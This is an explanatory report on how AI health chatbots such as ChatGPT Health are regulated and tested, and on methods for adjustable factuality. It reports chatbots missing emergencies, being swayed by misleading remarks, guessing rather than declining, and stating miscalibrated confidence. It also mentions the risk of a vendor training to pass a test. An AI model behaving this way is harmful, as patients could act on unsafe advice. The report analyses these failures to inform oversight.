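A clinical officer who uses AI Consult can reject its advice before it affects a patient. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, gives advice directly to the person who may be ill. Users can upload their medical records and ask it to explain a test result or help them prepare for an appointment. Its design also covers "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", so it has to distinguish symptoms that can wait from those that need a doctor or an emergency department. OpenAI controls how cautious that advice is, and users can't see the setting.

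The day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises clinicians. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for the same exemption, yet OpenAI released the product without FDA clearance.

### Four criteria for software that advises clinicians

In US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from that definition. To be excluded, software must meet all four criteria in the table. The examples come from the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and its public briefing on that guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

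| Criterion | The software must | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyse medical images, laboratory instrument signals or continuous sensor readings | Highlighting abnormalities on a scan |
| 2 | Work from medical information such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines | A diagnosis based on unverifiable sources |
| 3 | Support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement | An insulin dose calculator for patients |
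| 4 | Let the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | A prediction of heart trouble in the next 24 hours |

Eye-screening and chest X-ray products analyse images, so they need FDA review regardless of what they recommend. Warnings about drug interactions and allergies can qualify for the exemption. The FDA lists an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device because such an alarm gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. That description seems to fit the sepsis alerts from Epic and Duke, although the guidance isn't binding.

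Exempt software doesn't have to reach any minimum sensitivity or specificity. The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation results in plain language so clinicians can judge how well the software would work for their patients. The developer chooses the operating point, or the hospital does where the product allows it.

### What changed in January 2026

Congress wrote the four criteria, so the FDA could change only its interpretation of them. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics of the previous 2022 guidance had argued that it added conditions the law didn't contain. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the new version as an incremental update.

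The most practical change concerns software that recommends a single option. The FDA still thinks that a list of possible treatments supports a doctor's judgement, while a single specific answer fails criterion 3. But it now says it will not enforce device rules against single-answer software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Examples include software that recommends one antibiotic or gives a single score for long-term heart risk. These products are still legally devices, so the FDA could resume enforcement without action by Congress.

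This policy leaves developers to set a threshold. In one example, software may give a doctor a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the FDA doesn't say how improbable. Suppose that missing an alternative diagnosis would do 50 times as much harm as considering it needlessly. By the formula *H*/(*H* + *B*), the software should drop an alternative only if its probability is below about 2%. If missing it would do only 10 times as much harm, the cutoff would be about 9%. A doctor who sees one diagnosis can't know which cutoff the developer used unless the developer discloses it.

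The FDA also moved its test for time-critical uses from criterion 3 to criterion 4, and reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete leftover references to the old position. Urgent alarms are still subject to review, because software must meet criterion 4 to benefit from the new enforcement policy. The FDA reasons that people rely too much on automated suggestions, a tendency called automation bias, especially when they have no time to consider other information. Software that chooses between physiotherapy and a surgeon can therefore avoid enforcement if it is for chronic back pain, but not if it is for back pain after an accident. The FDA sets no limit in hours, and an official said at the briefing that some predictions of harm within 24 hours might still meet criterion 4.

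The FDA still recommends that developers explain the software's purpose, inputs, method and testing, and show what information about the patient is missing, so that clinicians can review the advice independently. It now also recommends putting the most useful information first and not overloading the clinician. A language model can qualify if it lets a clinician review the basis for its advice. That may be hard to show, because a model's written explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer.

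### How chatbots reach patients without the exemption

Criterion 3 covers only recommendations to health professionals, so the FDA says that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The fourth criterion suggests one reason is that most patients, unlike doctors, can't compare a recommendation with medical training and experience.

A vendor may be able to avoid device rules by selling a product for general wellness. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on the same day as the decision-support guidance, covers low-risk products that encourage things like sleep, exercise and healthy eating. Vendors may mention that a healthy lifestyle helps people live with diabetes. A wearable sensor may also prompt users to see a professional about an unusual reading, but the prompt can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend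 treatment.

A chatbot that explains blood tests would soon exceed those limits. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI products and that questions remain about how it applies to generative AI. Some companies already add generative AI features without FDA review. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, introduced AI-generated wellness advice in 2024 and said it did not need to apply to the FDA first.

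OpenAI relies instead on its product's stated purpose. It said at launch that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, rejects this position and calls the product's name misleading. The disclaimer is hard to reconcile with a feature that tells people how urgently to see a doctor.

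The FDA has shown little interest in testing this. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, told Fox Business in January that the agency would not try to "outrun that lion" when a product such as ChatGPT or Google was "simply providing information". OpenAI's product is therefore available because of the purpose the company declares and the regulator's restraint, neither of which depends on how often the product's advice is right.

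### The Mount Sinai test

Two days after the launch, researchers at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, began testing that advice. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short cases covering 21 areas of medicine. For each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently assigned the correct levels using published guidelines and agreed closely. Half of the cases had one correct level, and the rest had two acceptable ones.

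The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether the prompt included a remark that might sway the model, such as false reassurance.

Among emergencies with one correct level, ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. It also erred in the opposite direction. When the patient could safely stay at home, it recommended seeing a doctor in about 45 of 128 responses, or 35%. (The abstract lists 35% and 48% together as failures, but 48% is the share of emergencies it got right.)

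| Type of case | Scenarios | Responses | Wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could stay at home, symptoms only | 4 | 64 | 42 (66%) |
| Could stay at home, with test results or examination findings | 4 | 64 | 3 (5%) |
| Emergency: worsening asthma | 1 | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Emergency: diabetic ketoacidosis | 1 | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Textbook emergencies, tested later | 4 | 128 | 0 |

Someone at home often has only symptoms to describe, so the 66% figure may be more relevant to everyday use than the 35% average. Connecting medical records might help, but only if they contain recent, relevant results. But with only four scenarios, neither figure is a reliable estimate for minor complaints in general.

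In cases with two acceptable levels, the remark meant to sway the model clearly affected its recommendation, which shifted in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% of those without it. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate for race was too imprecise to rule out a serious effect.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT Health showed its message about crisis help to users who described suicidal thoughts. Across seven cases and 224 responses, the message appeared inconsistently, and the researchers found no simple pattern.

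### Two scenarios behind the 52%

The 52% comes from only two medical scenarios, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the 960 responses made the test look larger than it was, because changing details such as race or gender rarely changed the answer. Running the asthma case 32 times shows the error is repeatable, but gives little evidence about other emergencies.

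In reply to the reviewers, the researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to the emergency department every time. Adding these responses to the original ones would lower the overall failure rate to 17%, but that figure also depends on which emergencies were included. The researchers ran the extra cases more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

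The reviewers also criticised the format. Clinicians wrote orderly cases, while real users may ramble or leave things out. The prompt also made the model choose one of four letters, so it could not give conditional advice, such as going to hospital if the breathing gets worse. One reviewer added that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that error rates in real use are probably at least as high as theirs, because their cases were tidy. That is plausible for someone who describes symptoms badly, but a chatbot in an ordinary conversation can also ask questions and qualify its advice, so the real rates could be higher or lower. An earlier British study of general-purpose chatbots, which Healthcare Brew also mentions, had a different design and found that users got the wrong triage result most of the time.

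OpenAI says the product isn't for diagnosis, but this doesn't rebut the findings, because triage can fail without a formal diagnosis. A stronger objection is that the results are for a version from January 2026 and may no longer apply, since OpenAI has released several new models since then. For the same reason, a good result one month wouldn't guarantee that the advice is safe the next month.

### An operating point that users can't see

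Any system that sometimes sends people to hospital has a threshold for doing so, even if nobody has written it down as a number. OpenAI may never have decided how many needless hospital trips to accept in order to catch one emergency, but its training methods and instructions to the model effectively determine it.

Four levels of urgency have three such thresholds between them, and one can be too high while another is too low. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department too rarely for asthma and a doctor too often for minor complaints. Making it more cautious at every threshold would reduce the first error and increase the second. OpenAI could instead lower the threshold for emergencies and raise the one for seeing a doctor at all. Whether that would work depends on how well the model separates serious cases from minor ones.

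The model's explanations suggest that its threshold for recommending hospital was only part of the problem. In the asthma case, it described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but played down the danger because the patient could still speak in full sentences. This looks like a threshold that required too much certainty. In the diabetes case, it sometimes identified mild ketoacidosis correctly but recommended care outside hospital. Ketoacidosis is an emergency even when mild, so a better threshold wouldn't necessarily correct this error.

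A doctor reading either explanation could have spotted the mistake. Criterion 4 requires this kind of independent review, which a patient without medical training would struggle to do.

Users would also gain almost nothing by asking the model how confident it was and trusting only answers above a certain level. Its average stated confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. Among answers to the same case, confidence didn't predict accuracy at all.

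OpenAI has some evidence for its choices. It developed the product alongside HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations that it built with 262 physicians. One of HealthBench's main themes is when to refer someone to emergency care. But users can't learn from a high HealthBench score how often the product misses emergencies or raises false alarms, and OpenAI can change both rates when it updates the model. Missed emergencies harm users, while false alarms also take up emergency departments' time and delay other patients.

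### Guessing or declining to answer

Vendors also decide how a model responds when it can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Rates ranged from 4% to 59% in the firm's October 2026 report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and its November report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

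The last two columns below apply each rate to an imaginary test of 100 questions on which every model gets 60 right.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), maximum effort | 59% | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), maximum effort | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high effort | 11% | 4 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 2 | 38 |

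A lower rate means the model abstains more often when it would have been wrong, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer correctly. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would have a rate of 0%. The rate also doesn't measure how often caution makes a model withhold an answer it would have got right.

This is not a medical test, so the ranking might differ for questions about symptoms or drugs. The companies' health products may also use different models or instructions. Even so, the spread shows that leading vendors' defaults differ widely. Someone who chooses a chatbot for its price or reputation also gets its tendency to guess, usually without knowing how strong that tendency is.

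### The European position

EU device law has no direct equivalent of the US exemption for decision support. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs outside certification, whether its user is a doctor or a patient. But whether the law applies depends heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose, and software for lifestyle or well-being is exempt, so a disclaimer can affect whether a product is regulated in Europe too. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain out of ChatGPT Health's initial launch.

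The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, human oversight and a declared level of accuracy. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A chatbot might avoid the high-risk duties if its vendor successfully presents it as general information.

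### How strictly to regulate

Supporters of light regulation start from the fact that care is hard to get. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to health care is limited. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, written by safety researchers for STAT, also gives reasons for cautious enthusiasm, since patients could get better advice at little or no cost. For many people the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or no advice at all. If review delayed a useful product for a year, some of them would be harmed, and studies of the chatbot's errors would not count that harm.

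Makary argued that one inaccurate result was no reason to shut a product down, and that the FDA's old methods are poorly suited to software that keeps improving. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

Makary is right about single errors, since every diagnostic test makes some. But the Mount Sinai researchers found the same dangerous error in 28 of 32 responses to one scenario, and testing before launch could have revealed such a repeatable fault. The comparison with Google is also weak, because a search engine offers pages for the user to compare, whereas ChatGPT Health can give one recommendation based on the user's records. This makes the advice more useful when it is right, but users are also more likely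 to believe its mistakes.

Those who want stricter rules also point out that nobody with medical training checks the advice before the patient acts on it. The FDA took up this concern in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which proposes judging a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper also suggests tighter controls for products that patients use, because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). ChatGPT Health only gives advice, so it would rank low on independence, but a wrong answer about an emergency could be fatal.

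The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety of such devices because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is even stronger for a consumer chatbot, where there may be no doctor to share the responsibility. A disclaimer instead leaves the user responsible for judging when the advice is safe to follow.

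Reviewing one fixed version, as the FDA did with IDx-DR, would not work well for a chatbot that is updated often. A change control plan approved in advance might work better. The vendor could rerun an agreed set of triage cases before each update, publish the rates of missed emergencies and needless referrals, and hold back any version that did worse than an agreed limit. The test set would need far more than two emergency scenarios, and an outside body would have to keep some of the cases secret so that the vendor couldn't train the model to pass them.

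## Adjustable factuality: how a language model can be given a reliability setting

Vendors choose how readily their chatbots guess, and users mostly accept that choice. Researchers have tried several ways to make this adjustable. A prompt can state how confident the model must be before it answers. Separate software can delete doubtful claims from the model's answer. A developer can also train the model to include more or less detail, depending on how accurate the answer has to be.

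### A stated confidence target

Language models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

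Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, propose adding an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

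which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A mistake costs 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper lists 2, apparently a slip) and 9 points at 90%. This is the rule *H*/(*H* + *B*) again, with the benefit of a correct answer set at 1.

The proposal is for tests, but the same instruction could go into the prompt of a medical tool. If it works, raising the target should make the model decline more questions and get fewer wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An outsider can check for it without access to the model's internals by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the error rates.

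The evidence that models follow such instructions is mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a mistake. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. The models hardly ever declined, even when also told to use their confidence in deciding. On a very hard exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini scored −0.54 on a scale where declining every question scores 0.

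The researchers then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below the target, and GPT-5-mini's score rose to −0.09. Ordinary software can therefore enforce a threshold that a model fails to apply. The score stayed below zero because the model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, differing from its accuracy by an average of 58 percentage points.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a better result for Google's Gemma 27B, which declined more often as the stated threshold rose. The prompt gave Gemma the threshold itself, which may be easier to follow than a penalty that the model has to convert into a threshold. Without a stated threshold, Gemma declined only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, that default is appropriate only if a wrong answer does less harm than a correct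 answer does good, which would be hard to defend for medical advice.

A confidence target suits questions with a single answer, such as the maximum daily dose of a drug. But most medical answers contain many claims, some much more certain than others. If the model declined to answer because of one doubtful claim, the reader would lose the rest.

### Deleting claims below a cut-off

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that removes only the doubtful parts of an answer. Software splits the answer into separate claims, scores each one, deletes those that score below a cut-off and joins the rest back together. The score can come from prompting a model for a confidence estimate, counting how often the claim recurs across repeated answers to the same question, or comparing the claim with source documents. The score doesn't have to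 be a true probability, because the cut-off is set using answers that people have already checked.

Suppose a hospital wants at least 90% of its filtered answers to contain no false claims. It collects 99 answers to typical questions, and experts mark every claim in them as true or false. For each answer, the hospital records the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if there were none. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would remove all the errors from that answer. The hospital sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as its cut-off for all future answers. In general, with *n* checked answers and an error allowance of α, the cut-off is the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

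This works because the next patient's answer can be ranked with the other 99, making 100. If the patient's question is of the same kind as the others, the new answer's number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the filter removes every false claim. In the other ten, at least one false claim gets through, and nobody can tell this from the filtered answer.

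The table shows an invented answer to a patient who takes the blood pressure drug lisinopril and asks about using ibuprofen for back pain. It assumes that the 90th number, the cut-off for a 10% error allowance, is 0.80; the 95th, for 5%, is 0.90; and the 99th and highest, for 1%, is 0.97.

| Claim | True? | Score | 90% setting | 95% setting | 99% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Yes | 0.96 | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
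| Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective | Yes | 0.93 | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Taking both can harm the kidneys | Yes | 0.88 | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer choice | Yes | 0.85 | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |
| The danger to the kidneys is greater with a diuretic (water tablet) | Yes | 0.74 | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Taking the tablets two hours apart avoids the problem | No | 0.61 | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |

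At the 90% setting, the filter removes the false claim about timing but also a true warning about diuretics. At 95% it removes the kidney warning altogether. At 99% it removes everything, and the method counts the empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. A cut-off of 0.70 would have been enough for this answer, but the hospital can't know that in advance, and its cut-off also has to work for other answers in which false claims scored much higher.

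### How much of an answer survives

In the first tests with GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of error-free answers from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics, while keeping most of the claims.

Stricter settings have had greater drawbacks. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on three sets of 60 general-knowledge questions. The model searched for documents before answering, and the filter then removed claims to meet a 95% target.

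| Question set | Answers with anything left | Claims kept | Error-free, among answers with anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, the filter removed everything from five in six answers. Of the remaining answers, 89% had no errors, compared with 65% of unfiltered answers. This was still below the 95% target, which the method met only because empty answers count as correct.

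The gap was much wider in an earlier test with GPT-4o-mini. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports that 96% of filtered answers to Natural Questions had no errors, but only 10% had any content. Of those with content, 72% were error-free. Someone who chose "95% reliable" and received an answer would have had more than a one in four chance of reading something false. A percentage shown to users should therefore be based only on answers that have content.

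Small calibration sets explain part of the loss of content. Rehman and Yeh used 30 checked answers at a time, and at a 95% target the formula selects the highest of the 30 numbers. A single false claim with a very high score can then set the cut-off for every future answer.

Better scores would preserve more text. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that hand-designed scores can remove up to 60% of true claims at reliability settings above 90%. They trained a scoring formula that kept up to 141% more claims on mathematics problems at the same reliability. Their method also drops a claim if the filter has deleted an earlier step it depends on. Medical answers need a similar rule, because "halve this dose if you have kidney disease" makes no sense and could be dangerous if the filter has deleted the sentence that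 gives the dose.

### Training a model to follow the setting

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to make the filter unnecessary. Their method, Factuality-Controlled Generation, trains the model to leave out details as needed to meet the factuality level a user requests, such as 90%.

The researchers had Mistral-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, write biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 split each biography into separate facts. The researchers then asked Mistral whether each fact was true or false, and took the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. They deleted facts one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence, until the required share of the remaining facts agreed with Wikipedia. GPT-4 then joined these into readable prose.

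The researchers repeated this for targets of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, creating up to ten versions of each biography. They left out a version if no amount of deletion would meet its target. This produced 3,302 examples about 450 of the people for training, and 396 about the other 50 for deciding when to stop training. Each example paired a version with a matching request, such as to output information the model deems "90% confident".

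They then tested the model on biographies of 183 other people. The table shows how often at least the requested share of facts was correct.

| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Telling the untrained model to be accurate did not help. Training had its clearest effect at the 100% target, where the number of biographies without an error rose from none to about 43, though about three quarters still contained at least one fact that Wikipedia didn't support. At 80%, the trained model met the target in only about five more biographies than the untrained model did with no instruction, a difference that could easily be chance.

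A user who wanted at least 80% of the facts in a biography to be correct would have done better to ask for 100%, since a biography with no errors also meets the 80% target. Asking for 100% met that target at least 23.6% of the time, while asking for 80% met it 18.7% of the time. Average accuracy rose with the requested level, but the requested level was a poor guide to the accuracy a user would get.

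At similar levels of accuracy, the trained model included slightly more facts than the untrained one. Gong and colleagues say that prompts also fail to control more advanced models reliably, but they trained only Mistral-7B, which is far weaker than the models behind today's chatbots. A larger model might learn the setting much better. Medical answers might also be harder to train on than biographies, because there is no single reference work to check each claim against.

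### Three meanings of "90% reliable"

Gong and colleagues instruct the model to give information in which it has 90% confidence. However, their training examples require 90% of an answer's facts to be correct, and they report how many answers meet that requirement. In conformal factuality, the percentage is instead the chance that an entire answer is free of errors.

| What the 90% measures | Meaning | Where it applies |
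|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a claim | Each claim has at least a 90% chance of being correct | Kalai and colleagues' target; the wording of Gong and colleagues' instruction |
| Share of claims correct | At least nine claims in ten in this answer are correct | Gong and colleagues' training and scoring |
| Chance that a whole answer is correct | At least nine answers in ten contain no false claims | Conformal factuality |

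The average share of correct claims in an answer can be much higher than the chance that the whole answer is correct. Suppose an answer has ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being correct, and that errors occur independently. On average, 90% of the claims will be correct, but the chance that at least nine are correct is 74%, and the chance that all ten are correct is only 35%. For a 90% chance that the whole answer is correct, each claim would need about a 99% chance of being correct.

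A patient who saw a dial marked "90%" could reasonably assume any of these meanings. If 90% meant the share of claims that are correct, an answer with nine correct remarks about diet and a wrong dose would pass. A whole-answer guarantee is stricter, but it counts a wrong remark about diet as heavily as a wrong dose. A long answer is also more likely to fail because it contains more claims.

### Tests on medical text

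Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied conformal filtering to a large set of medical questions. At a 90% setting, filtering with the usual score kept 24% of the claims, and filtering with a score trained for the purpose kept 39%. One question was how often people need a shingles vaccine. The model's four-sentence reply was almost entirely deleted under a 90% guarantee but left almost intact under a 63% guarantee.

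Cherian and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure. They aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and calculated the level of reliability they could then promise. The levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed accuracy well. A reader would get a nearly complete answer with a label such as "63%", but would not know which claim to doubt.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, which limits the share of false claims in an answer. This is difficult because deleting more text doesn't always reduce that share. If one claim in six is false and the filter deletes a true one, the share rises from one sixth to one fifth. The paper extends the mathematics to cover such cases. In a test on medical questions, the method kept more of the correct claims than existing methods and controlled the error rate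 more tightly.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps professionals check summaries a language model has written of medical records, conversations and articles. The software flags summary sentences that the source may not support, without deleting them. It separately flags source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. The researchers set it so that at most 15% of summaries should contain an unflagged unsupported sentence, and so that it should miss, on average, at most 15% of the important omissions in a document. It met both targets on all five kinds of text.

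| Source text | Summary sentences flagged | Unsupported sentences caught | Source sentences flagged | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 14% | 87.5% | 29% | 88.7% |
| Hospital stays | 14% | 85.7% | 62% | 89.5% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 24% | 82.9% | 26% | 90.4% |
| Discharge records | 23% | 94.9% | 66% | 90.9% |
| Biomedical articles | 8% | 86.2% | 72% | 92.1% |

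Checking for unsupported sentences takes fairly little work, since a clinician has to review no more than a quarter of a short text. Getting the same protection by rejecting whole summaries would have meant discarding between 28% and 84% of them. Finding omissions takes much more work. In the discharge records, the software flagged an average of 236 source sentences per summary, so the clinician would have to reread about two thirds of the original.

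The researchers used GPT-5 to identify errors when setting the thresholds and a smaller model from the same family to score the sentences, so both models could miss the same errors. They therefore had two clinicians label 46 documents. The software had flagged 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences that the clinicians identified. For conversations, it missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's judgement and 21.0% by the other's, so whether it met the 15% target depended on which clinician judged what was important.

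In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with the software's help. Without it, they noticed 50% of the important omissions. With it, they noticed 60%, an increase that could be chance, but the clinician or the software highlighted 79%, and the reviews took no longer. According to a language model's check of the edited summaries, clinicians reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the software. They also corrected unsupported sentences about as often whether or not the software had flagged them, so the flags, like many drug alerts, did not clearly change what clinicians did.

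### Guarantees that hold only on average

A conformal guarantee applies to the average across all questions. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's questions are about common conditions and 20% are about rare ones. If 95% of its answers about common conditions and 70% of its answers about rare ones are free of errors, the overall figure is 90%. The chatbot would meet a 90% target even though its answers about rare conditions were six times as likely to contain an error.

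Cherian and colleagues saw this pattern in biographies, where filtered answers were much less reliable for people who probably appear less often in the model's training data. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) reports it in simulated questions of varying difficulty, where a single cut-off allowed too many errors on hard questions and was stricter than necessary on easy ones. A cut-off that varied with difficulty kept the error rate near the 10% target throughout. This method selects a set of possible answers that should include a correct one, rather than filtering claims.

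Cherian and colleagues can also extend the guarantee to particular groups of questions, such as those from one area of medicine. The developer must name the groups in advance and have enough checked answers for each, much as a tuberculosis programme needs confirmed cases for every group with its own threshold. No method can guarantee the same reliability for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data.

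The guarantee also fails if new questions or answers differ from the checked ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from a different model. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, especially at strict settings and in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the checked answers restored the target but left many more answers empty.

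A new drug or an outbreak could change the questions people ask a medical chatbot, and the answers could change whenever the vendor updates the model. Each time, experts might have to check a new set of answers. Using a language model as the checker, as Rehman and Yeh did, is cheaper, but if the checker accepts false claims, the cut-off will be too low and the stated guarantee will be wrong.

### When the deleted claim is a warning

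A guarantee against false claims does not limit how many true claims the filter removes. In the invented ibuprofen answer, the filter deleted the warning about diuretics at the 90% setting. A patient taking a diuretic would read four accurate statements and might not realise that they were in more danger than other people.

Warnings may be especially likely to disappear when a claim's score depends on how often it recurs across repeated answers. A model might mention a common side effect every time but a rare, serious one in only two of five answers, so the rare one gets a low score even though it is true. This is an inference from how the score works, not a measured result. A developer could test it by having doctors label the warnings in a set of answers and counting how many remain at each setting.

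The threshold formula suggests that warnings should have a lower cut-off than other claims. A model might need to be more than 90% sure of a dose before stating it. But if leaving out a true warning does 20 times as much harm as including a needless one, the model should include the warning when its probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. The model would therefore need separate cut-offs for doses and warnings. Bedi and colleagues list weighting errors by severity as future work.

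Software could also make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. Mohri and Hashimoto's mathematics allows this, although their tests used deletion. In their example, a model asked where Abraham Lincoln was born could name a farm or, more safely, answer "Kentucky". In the ibuprofen answer, the uncertain warning about diuretics could become "some other medicines make this more dangerous, so check with a pharmacist". That is less informative, but it would still prompt a patient who takes a diuretic to ask.

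## Whether clinicians or patients should control the setting

If a developer makes a language model's reliability adjustable, someone has to choose the level, and doctors or patients could do so. The clearest argument for letting them choose comes from a 2022 commentary in *Nature Medicine* by Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski. Their argument concerns diagnostic software, where the choice is a trade-off between missed disease and false alarms.

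### The case for personal thresholds

Birch and colleagues use the example of breast screening software that analyses a mammogram and can recommend recalling the woman, typically for a biopsy. If the developer builds in one threshold, every woman gets a recommendation that reflects the same view of how bad each error is. But women's views differ. One might accept many needless tests to avoid a missed cancer, while another might care more about avoiding unnecessary surgery.

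Suppose the ADNEX model for ovarian tumours gives two women each a 20% probability of cancer. One thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless advanced operation, so her threshold is 5% and she should choose the operation. The other thinks it is only 1.5 times as bad, so her threshold is 40% and she should choose conservative surgery. With a built-in threshold of 10%, the model would recommend the advanced operation to both. If their probability were 2% or 60%, both women should choose the same surgery, so personal thresholds matter only for patients in the range where reasonable people disagree.

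Current thresholds rarely come from patients' values. Dominitz and Manski searched the literature published since Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 paper and found that practitioners have generally not used its method for setting thresholds, which requires knowing how patients value each outcome. They find it curious that the 1.66% threshold for drugs to prevent breast cancer does not vary with a woman's age or other illnesses, which could change how much each error would harm her.

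### Six pathways and a questionnaire

Birch and colleagues compare six ways of using AI in breast screening.

| Pathway | What the AI provides | Who takes account of the patient's values | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
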